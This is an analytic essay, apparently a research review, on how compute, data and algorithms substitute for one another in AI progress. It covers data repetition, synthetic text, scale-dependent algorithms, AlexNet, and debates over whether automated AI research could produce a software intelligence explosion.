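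It is unclear how much of this carries over to the largest models, which are trained on trillions of tokens. Qin and colleagues fitted a limit on how much repetition can add, and it falls as models grow. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fit implies that repetition can add at most about four times the original text for a model of 600 million parameters, and about one and a half times for a model of 7 billion. They trained nothing larger than 600 million parameters, so the second figure is an extrapolation. Chai and Xiong also find that larger models benefit from fewer epochs. With the text fixed, the best number fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. But they find that repeated tokens keep more of their value when a model is trained on more tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues find that they keep less. Chai and Xiong's evidence for this is stronger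 because they read the value from measured runs. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted law, where small errors in the loss can cause large errors in the value.

### Synthetic text

Compute can also produce new text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two ways a language model can do this. It can rewrite existing web pages, for example as clear encyclopedia prose or questions and answers, or it can write textbook-style material from scratch.

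Qin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rewriting the training text sped up training three- to tenfold. In their own tests, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, training on the rewritten text worked better than repeating the original for models below about 50 million parameters, and worse for models above about 190 million. They extrapolate that rewriting would have almost no value for models of 7 billion parameters or more. They left out the compute used for rewriting, which makes rewriting look more efficient than it is.

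A larger model may learn little from a weak rewriter's text, however, so these results don't settle how useful text from the best current models would be. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that AI companies were already using substantial compute to rewrite text, and that OpenAI had described synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. A strong model may also add facts and reasoning from its own, larger training set, in which case part of the gain comes from that data, not just from compute.

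### From loss to useful ability

Loss can fall smoothly while abilities improve unevenly, because the loss averages over every token in a large body of text and most tokens have little to do with any particular task. Under the corrected fit, Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 8 percent of its total loss. The example's 40 percent cut in reducible loss would therefore lower its total loss by about 3 percent, and nobody could tell from that figure alone what the model had learned to do.

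When a task has many steps, a small improvement at each step looks like a sudden gain on the whole task. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 36 percent of the time.

Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven. On a collection of exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale. On some tasks ability appeared abruptly, and on others it fell before it rose.

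Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. Under that condition, a benchmark score can change much more than the loss does without any change in σ, the elasticity of substitution.

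The rule covers models before any further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models with lower loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples. The rule also doesn't cover a lab that replaces web pages with rewritten text, because that changes the training data. Qin and colleagues found that the lower losses from repeated and rewritten text carried over to benchmarks, but a lab still has to test a model's abilities as well as its loss to know how well compute has replaced fresh data.

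## Do better algorithms replace compute or depend on it?

Forecasters usually assume that algorithm quality, A, and training compute, T, multiply. In the capability function Y = G(A × T), a method that raises A tenfold increases capability as much as using ten times the compute, whether the training run takes 10¹⁸ operations or 10²⁶.

All combinations of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T with the same product give the same capability, so the elasticity of substitution is 1, as in Cobb-Douglas. A better algorithm is equivalent to the same multiple of compute even with a hundred times more chips, and neither compute nor algorithms can build up an overhang. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows this as a line on a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute. Each innovation shifts the line left without changing its slope.

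The convention also shapes how researchers measure A. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers can't observe it directly, so they credit algorithms with whatever growth in capability compute doesn't account for. Estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an improvement of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes gains made after the main training run, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) credits improvements shared by all developers with only a 7.5-fold gain, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

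Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on whether they are right to multiply software gains by compute. Forethought's simulation of automated AI research holds compute fixed and counts a thousandfold gain in software as three years of recent progress. If better algorithms need larger training runs, fixed compute would yield only part of that gain.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is min(A, T) × T. With A and T both at 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability goes up a hundredfold. Without the better algorithm, the same increase in T would have raised capability only tenfold.

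### A method that helps only at large scale

Some real algorithms behave a little like this. Until about 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds on the same web text at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. They fitted the reducible loss to a power law in compute, C:

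LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer starts out worse, because 86.2 is larger than 39.7, but its loss falls faster. The values in the table come from the two formulas.

| Compute (operations) | LSTM's reducible loss | Transformer's reducible loss | Compute the Transformer saves in matching the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.3 | 5.3 | none |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 2.8 | 7-fold |
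| 10¹⁹ | 2.1 | 1.5 | 49-fold |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 0.8 | 340-fold |

At 10¹² operations, the LSTM would be the better choice, and the Transformer would need nearly twice the compute to match it. The fits use runs from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁸ operations, so the crossing point and the bottom rows are extrapolations.

The last column is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method changes the compute needed for a given performance. It doesn't depend on how anyone scores capability, because it compares only runs that perform equally well. Here the gain grows with scale and depends on whether one starts from an LSTM run or a Transformer run, whereas the usual convention treats it as the same for every run. A Transformer can match an LSTM run of 10²² operations with 340 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 3,200 times more compute to match a Transformer run of 10²².

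With such a pair of methods, surplus chips can build up an overhang only if the lab switches late. A lab that always used the better method would switch at 10¹³ operations, where the two are equal. Its loss would then fall by 19 percent instead of 14 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, with no sudden drop. A lab that scaled up LSTMs to 10¹⁹ operations before discovering the Transformer would cut its reducible loss by 30 percent at once by switching.

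Long delays in noticing a better method may be rare, because its advantage gets easier to see as it grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. The Chinchilla correction, which moved compute from model size toward data, fits this pattern. According to the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the earlier overemphasis on model size made little difference until training runs became huge, and researchers found the mistake fairly soon after that.

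### How much past progress needed scale

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where that gain came from. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, changing the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer. Most changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient at that small scale, compared with the 21.7 times they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied.

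They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, together 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be as small as 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years.

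Much of what looks like progress from new algorithms may therefore be the growing benefit of one old change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers that share one design. Their efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

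The totals depend heavily on the extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI also objects to the first version of the study's dependence on extrapolation, and adds that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. The central claim, that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, is better supported because the growth already appears within the measured range.

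Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested more recent methods on small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one method at a time and counted the training steps needed to match the unmodified model's loss. Two of the methods were meant to make attention, the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to one another, more efficient. In the smaller model, their compute-equivalent gains were 0.67 and 0.52, where a value below 1 means the method did worse than the unmodified model. In the larger model, the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96.

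Sanderson and colleagues class both methods as compute-dependent, but neither helped at either size. The larger size is only about twice the smaller, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of normal training. Their evidence that compute-dependent methods bring large gains comes from published results, such as the 20- to 50-fold gain for the original Transformer.

Somewhat unexpectedly, the methods classed as compute-independent helped the larger model less. Layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), rotary embeddings (which encode word order) and a faster implementation of attention gave a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. If that decline continued, more compute would make these methods less valuable, the opposite of an overhang. Data filtering may behave the same way. Forethought cites a study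 in which it helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute.

Algorithmic gains may depend on compute more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a constant 2-fold advantage. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10²² operations, and the other estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰. These figures are rough, since the two studies differ on the size of the advantage.

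Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of model design and data more directly. They trained published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised scores as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times the compute. The gain from one barely depended on the other.

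Patel and Han argue that work on model design still mattered, mainly because it made large training runs possible. Bigger models run out of memory or become unstable without it. On that view, the small measured gain is expected, because methods meant for large models were run at small scale.

As long as compute grows steadily, the choice between the two accounts hardly affects a forecast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a constant multiplier for algorithms and notes that a steeper scaling curve would not change its results, because it has the same effect as faster growth. The accounts lead to different forecasts if compute stops growing, in which case Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow substantially.

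Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this follows. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up and therefore looked for them. With compute fixed, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. It is similar to the lab switching methods when chips are scarce, and it would shrink any overhang. Past data can't show how many such algorithms exist, because the largest labs have never had to search for them.

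### Gains added after training

Other methods improve an existing model, often with very little training compute. They include fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software around the model that, for example, splits a problem among several copies of it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare these methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much compute a model without the method would need to match the score of a model with it, then divided that by the compute actually used.

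| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that makes the model an agent | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
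| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a math benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the gains are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running their own tests. The gains are also specific to particular tasks. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have. It did not help on many other language benchmarks, so it could not have replaced a training run that large.

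Three of the four methods in the table also trade one kind of compute for another. Picking the best of 100 answers avoids the need for a 26-fold larger training run, but each answer then takes 200 times as much compute. That trade is worthwhile for someone who needs a few answers, but not for a service with millions of users.

The most important recent case is reasoning models. According to a 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's survey, the early ones improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by an amount equivalent to using roughly 10 times the training compute. Much of the later gain came from more chips, as developers scaled up the models' reinforcement learning. Anthropic once informally estimated that all methods applied after the main training run give gains equivalent to tripling compute each year, but it didn't explain the estimate.

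These methods can improve AI capability faster than new chips can, because a developer can apply them to a finished model without waiting for the next training run. They also seem to depend on scale. Davidson and colleagues report that many work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more. A large model can therefore have abilities that nobody has yet found a way to use.

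### Image recognition in 2012

Image recognition is the best-known possible example of existing algorithms becoming more useful once more compute and data were available. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters, date from the 1980s. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, using about 7,000 images and 10,000 parameters. The method needed more computing power, which graphics processors (GPUs) later supplied, and more labeled pictures, which came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009.

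From 2010, an annual contest tested programs on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories. A program got five guesses for each picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters that they had trained on 1.2 million images for five or six days, using two GPUs. The table lists the winners' error rates when they used no extra training images.

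| Year | Winner's error rate | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

Progress in 2012 clearly broke with the earlier trend. At the previous year's pace, the fall in error rate from 25.8 to 16.4 percent would have taken about five years. The 2012 runner-up, which used older methods on the same images, had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The gain required a convolutional network large enough to learn from the images, since more images alone had not produced it.

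This looks like a late switch between two crossing curves. By 2012, data and chips had grown well past the point where convolutional networks became the better method for photographs, so switching to them brought a large gain at once. They had become the better method earlier for smaller problems. Convolutional networks were reading bank checks in the 1990s, and one trained on GPUs won a contest for recognizing traffic signs in 2011.

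Some of AlexNet's methods were also new. To keep the network from memorizing its training images, Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Hinton's group had introduced the technique that same year. Without it, the network overfitted badly. The 1989 design alone would probably have done worse than AlexNet even with the chips and images of 2012, although we can't tell from the contest results by how much.

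AlexNet's win in 2012 looks more like a jump followed by faster progress than a one-time release of old ideas. If AlexNet had only used up a surplus of ideas, progress should have slowed afterwards. The largest drop in percentage points did come in 2012, at 9.4 compared with 4.7 the following year, but the error rate fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015. Part of the reason is that researchers kept finding ways to train deeper networks, from 8 layers in AlexNet to 152 in the 2015 winner.

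Algorithms have improved steadily. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. They also cite Grace (2013), who found that progress in older fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation, mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve.

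## How much can extra researchers speed up AI research when compute is fixed?

Finding a better algorithm takes ideas and chips to test them on. If AI systems supply the ideas, research labor could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips hardly changes, because software is much easier to copy than hardware. Each better algorithm would let the same chips run more AI researchers to look for the next one. Writers on the subject call this loop a software-only singularity or a software intelligence explosion. Whether it speeds up or dies away depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research compute, and on which of the two is scarcer today.

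### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Suppose first that labor is the only input to research. One number then decides the outcome:

r = λ / (1−φ)

Here λ and φ are the exponents on research effort and algorithm quality (A) in the progress function. In the long run, A grows r percent for every 1 percent increase in effort. Once AI systems do the research, effort grows in proportion to A, so each doubling of A takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more if r is below 1.

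Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, and converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. In four other fields, including computer vision and linear programming, the median estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate and a count of publishing authors. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32.

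From this work, Epoch AI concluded that a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if researcher effort is the only input. It no longer accepts that condition. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research also needs data from experiments, which require compute. Among the software fields Epoch AI examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it can't show whether they complement labor or substitute for it.

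Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that this value is low enough for a software-only singularity to fizzle out before efficiency improves tenfold. It added that software libraries and AI coding tools had automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding up research. But it called the evidence low-quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more.

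### Three conditions for explosive growth

Whitfill and Wu worked out when the loop would produce explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate of A rises without limit. Their AI can replace any human researcher and needs c units of compute per copy, so research labor is

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers and K_inf is the compute available for running AI. Only A changes. Before long the AI copies greatly outnumber the humans, so L grows in proportion to A, and the progress function takes the form dA/dt ∝ A^p. Growth is explosive if p is above 1.

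The exponent p depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If σ is above 1, labor can substitute for compute well enough that research effort eventually grows in proportion to labor. Effort enters the progress function with the exponent λ, so p is φ + λ. If σ is exactly 1, effort grows only as L^(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute, and p is φ + (1−γ)λ. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling as labor grows, so p is just φ.

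The table applies these conditions to Forethought's median values, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75, with γ = 0.5. The last column assumes that the first doubling of A takes six months.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35 | 22% less | 2.3 years |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 1.05 | 3% less | 15 years |
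| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75 | 19% more | never |

Physical limits would end the process before anything became infinite. But two cases that both satisfy their conditions can differ greatly in practice, as the gap between 2.3 and 15 years shows.

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because algorithms would then improve explosively even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI researchers. The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1, the threshold in Epoch AI's earlier work. When σ = 1, the threshold rises to 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute, so r must exceed 2 if γ is one half and 3 if γ is two thirds.

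*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of two thirds. In its proxy, based on AI labs, compute grows at a rate of 1.3, labor at 0.85 and algorithm quality at 1.1. Dividing output growth by the weighted growth of inputs gives an r of about 0.96. With compute fixed, only labor's third of that counts, or 0.32, which is below the 1 needed to sustain the loop. Forethought's values also fall short at this weight, since 0.75 + 0.6/3 is 0.95. The loop can therefore die out even if compute and labor are not gross complements, because compute has a large weight.

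The condition for σ below 1 describes the distant future, when there is far more labor than the chips can use. But with Forethought's values, A accelerates at first. Labor's output elasticity is 0.5 at a balanced start, and A keeps accelerating until the elasticity falls to 0.42, where λ times the elasticity equals 1−φ. This happens once labor has grown 2.3-fold if ρ = −0.4, or 5.4-fold if ρ = −0.2.

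An acceleration that ends after a 2.3-fold improvement is within Epoch AI's tenfold limit, whose origin Forethought could not work out. But the result depends as much on the returns to research as on ρ, because Forethought's values give an r of 2.4, only slightly above the threshold of 2. If r were 4, acceleration would last until labor had grown 16-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 243-fold at ρ = −0.2. In every case, A keeps improving after the acceleration ends, but at a declining percentage rate.

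### The maximum speed of research

In its reply to Epoch AI, Forethought asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of brilliant AI researchers joined today's labs and the chips stayed the same. In a CES function with equal weights, the answer is the maximum speed that fixed compute allows. The table compares this ceiling with the speed from a thousandfold increase in labor, and with the ceiling if compute had a weight of two thirds.

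| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, compute weight two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 | 15 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Applied directly to AI research, these would put the maximum speed somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's. Forethought thinks the true ρ is higher than most of these estimates. Some of its reasons are general, such as the narrow range of the data and the tendency of long-run estimates to be closer to zero. Others are specific to AI research and vary in strength.

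Studies of manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster thinkers. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times. That exceeds the maximum of 5.7 for unlimited labor at ρ = −0.4, so the guess and the model can't both be right. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the comparison shows why it matters whether talent acts as more labor, subject to the same ceiling, or gets more out of each experiment.

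Another reason is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given capability. Whitfill and Wu's conditions leave this out, because they do not let a better A increase effective research compute. This reason is the strongest of Forethought's if the useful experiments are on models of a fixed capability, but it is much weaker if labs need experiments on models close to the best ones.

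Forethought also doubts the implied maximum speedups, considering a limit below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. It reasons that abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimize every layer of the software and come up with better ideas, while a washing-machine factory has few such options. This is an intuition about the quantity in dispute, and Forethought grants that a skeptic could accept a low maximum. The values of ρ that the intuition rules out also depend on compute's weight. If that weight is two thirds, even ρ = −0.2 gives a maximum below 10×.

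The last reason is that labs need only one good route to better AI. Some routes may rely on large experiments, and others on small experiments, scaffolding or AI-generated data. Compute is a bottleneck only if it limits every route. In the extreme, enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, replacing the chips. Forethought does not think this is feasible, but the example shows that fixed compute can't impose a strict ceiling if labor is unlimited.

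Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would limit progress only in the late stages of an explosion. It says that values of ρ in this range give similar predictions in the early stages. That seems generous given the table, where a thousand times the labor makes research 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0).

Parallel work reduces these gains further. In its later simulation, Forethought considers an AI that replaces each researcher with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labor. With λ = 0.6, this speeds up progress about 7.7-fold under Cobb-Douglas, close to the simulation's median of 8. At ρ = −0.2 the speedup is 4-fold, and each doubling of A takes about 10 percent longer than the last, as long as algorithmic gains do not reduce the compute that experiments need.

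Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. That is nearly 17 doublings. Software progress is now 1.5 to 2 doublings a year by Epoch AI's figures, so research would have to average about 8 to 10 times its present speed. If labor and compute have equal weights, a speedup that large is possible at ρ = −0.2 but not at ρ = −0.4. Most of the disagreement between Forethought and Epoch AI is over values of ρ in that range.

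### Bob, the abacus and the starting point

These maximum speeds all depend on the assumption that labor and compute are in balance today. A commenter on Forethought's note challenged that assumption with a thought experiment in which one person, Bob, does all the AI research in a world with today's chips. Bob is as able as a median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If he assumed that labor and compute were in balance in his world, he could conclude from ρ = −0.4 that even billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster. But real AI companies, with ordinary human staff, obviously work far more than a few times faster than Bob.

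Inputs enter the CES function in the same way, so the same reasoning applies to compute. In a second imaginary world, the companies have all their present staff, but their only compute is a man with an abacus. They could conclude that modern chips, which do 10¹⁵ operations a second, would make their progress only a few times faster.

Both conclusions go wrong because they use the balanced ceiling in an unbalanced world. By the limit given earlier for relieving a single input, unlimited labor multiplies research effort by

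s^(1/ρ)

where s is compute's present output elasticity. The formula gives the familiar 5.7 when s is one half and ρ is −0.4. If one input is already in surplus, s is different, and so is the remaining gain.

| Present situation | s at ρ = −0.4 | Gain from unlimited labor, ρ = −0.4 | Gain from unlimited labor, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor in hundredfold surplus | 0.86 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 5.7 | 32 |
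| Compute in hundredfold surplus | 0.14 | 144 | 534 |

Bob's world belongs in the bottom row, or below it. Most of the 144-fold gain comes from a compute overhang. So when σ is low, more researchers would achieve little if compute is now the scarcer input, but a great deal if labor is.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the note, defended the balanced start. He argued that AI companies pay very high salaries for talent and their researchers constantly ask for more compute, so a little more of either must be worth a lot. In Bob's world, nobody would pay for more chips because Bob couldn't use the ones available. In the abacus world, an extra researcher would be nearly worthless. In either world, people could see which input was the bottleneck and would not use the balanced ceiling.

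The rough argument from salaries and requests shows that s is not close to 0 or 1, but nobody could tell from researchers' complaints whether s is one half or two thirds. Raising s from one half to two thirds halves the maximum speed at ρ = −0.4 and cuts it by more than three quarters at ρ = −0.2.

### Compute has grown much faster than labor

The commenter's historical objection is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet's win in 2012, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew by perhaps three or four orders of magnitude. Adjusted for quality and the difficulty of working in parallel, effective labor may have grown by only two.

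The most cautious of these figures is a ten-thousandfold rise in compute relative to labor. With ρ at −0.4, if the inputs were in balance in 2012, s would now be about 0.02. One percent more compute would raise research effort by only 0.02 percent, and unlimited labor would raise it more than 10,000-fold. That is the overhang the commenter had in mind, and it is hard to reconcile with the companies' eagerness to buy chips. If the inputs are instead in balance today, labor would have been in ten-thousandfold surplus in 2012, and unlimited researchers would have sped up progress then by about 6 percent. The commenter found that implausible too, because extra labor would plainly have helped even when labs had a hundredth of today's compute.

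The problem disappears when the inputs substitute easily for each other. Under Cobb-Douglas, s stays the same however far the two inputs diverge, so both could have been valuable in 2012 and still be valuable now. Davidson found the objection compelling against a CES function of labor and raw compute, and said it moved his estimate of ρ for such a function further toward values above −0.2.

Another commenter replied that labs bought much more compute partly because it became cheaper relative to labor. If the relative price of compute falls a hundredfold, a cost-minimizing lab with σ = 0.7 buys about 25 times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2 buys 10,000 times as much. A rising ratio of compute to researchers is therefore evidence about σ only when compared with the change in relative price.

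The reply does not change the prediction that, with σ = 0.7 in this example, spending on compute relative to wages would fall to a quarter of its former level, because the price of compute drops a hundredfold and the quantity rises only 25-fold. The first commenter thought it clearly false that AI companies spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Other adjustments could narrow the gap between the inputs, but each needs its own evidence. For example, if extra compute also has diminishing returns, effective compute has grown by fewer than eight orders of magnitude.

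### Near-frontier experiments as the input

Davidson's main answer was to change the input. Perhaps researchers need a certain number of near-frontier experiments, runs whose compute is a sizeable fraction of that used to train the largest current model, and not a certain amount of raw compute. Whitfill and Wu put this in a formula:

E = x × K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute of the frontier training run, and x is how many times larger the frontier run is than the smallest experiments researchers can extrapolate from. If K_res equals K_tra and researchers must test ideas at full scale, the lab can run one experiment. If they can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the lab can run 1,000 experiments.

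E stays the same when research and training compute both grow tenfold, so eight orders of magnitude of growth in compute may not raise E at all. Davidson guessed that E had fallen slightly over the past decade while effective labor had grown about tenfold. If the inputs were balanced at the start of the decade, then at ρ = −0.4 one percent more labor now raises research effort by 0.28 percent, down from 0.5 percent at the start. Compute would be more of a bottleneck than before, but extra labor would still help, which seemed roughly realistic to him. This measure also explains why labs keep spending more on compute, since they have to do so just to keep E from falling.

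The same change weakens Forethought's case for an explosion. From that position, unlimited labor would speed up research only 2.3-fold. A better algorithm no longer allows more experiments, because it raises the effective compute of the research runs and the frontier run in the same proportion, so A cancels out of the formula. Only better extrapolation, a higher x, can add experiments when compute is fixed.

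Forethought's note had already argued against the version in which near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. A commenter pointed out that this may not hold for an individual company. A lab that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments at a thousandth of the scale. Davidson suspected, without much confidence, that training runs had also grown faster than companies' total compute. Whitfill and Wu tested the question with company data and got opposite answers about σ depending on whether they measured raw compute or near-frontier experiments.

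### Slower researchers and a one-sided bottleneck

The commenter offered another thought experiment against models with a low maximum speed. Suppose a company has OpenAI's resources but employs only aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans. The best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then a company whose staff all matched OpenAI's best researcher and thought ten times faster should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI. It would be surprising if the returns to talent stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

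In a CES function with negative ρ, cutting labor slows research by a larger factor than increasing labor by the same multiple speeds it up. If labor and compute start with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a tenfold cut in labor slows research fourfold, while a tenfold increase speeds it up only 2.4-fold. A large slowdown from losing researchers therefore doesn't refute the model by itself. It is still fair to object that the model relies on a coincidence, because the curve has to bend somewhere and starting with equal weights puts the bend near today's staffing.

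On the near-frontier version of the model, the aliens would be too slow to write code for all the experiments their compute could run, so more compute would hardly help them. Davidson thought it would help, because they could have computers search automatically through many model designs, or run every experiment at a large scale. Biological evolution produced intelligence with almost no insight and a vast number of trials. Davidson called this objection probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though a defender of the model could still argue that the aliens would have no use for more chips.

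The commenter's own suggestion for rescuing a low maximum speed was a one-sided bottleneck. More compute always speeds up research, while labor adds a multiplier that stops growing once experiments are as well designed as they can be. In a simple version,

Y = K × g(L)

where g rises from 1 today toward a limit of, say, 10. The commenter noted an odd implication: if compute and labor grow together indefinitely, further labor eventually has no value. Davidson found this less strange, since frontier models grow too and experiments that are tiny by comparison may teach researchers nothing.

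In a CES function, a ceiling on what extra labor can achieve with fixed compute always comes with an overhang, meaning that a surplus of researchers increases the proportional gain from new compute. This model has the ceiling but no overhang, because ten times the compute multiplies output by ten whether labor is scarce or abundant. If research works like this, extra chips would raise an automated lab's output by the same proportion as a human lab's, and a compute bottleneck would be no reason to expect a surge when new chips arrive.

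### The AI Futures Project's model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines most of these ideas. It simulates the automation of AI research in stages, using separate production functions for coding, running experiments and choosing which experiments to run.

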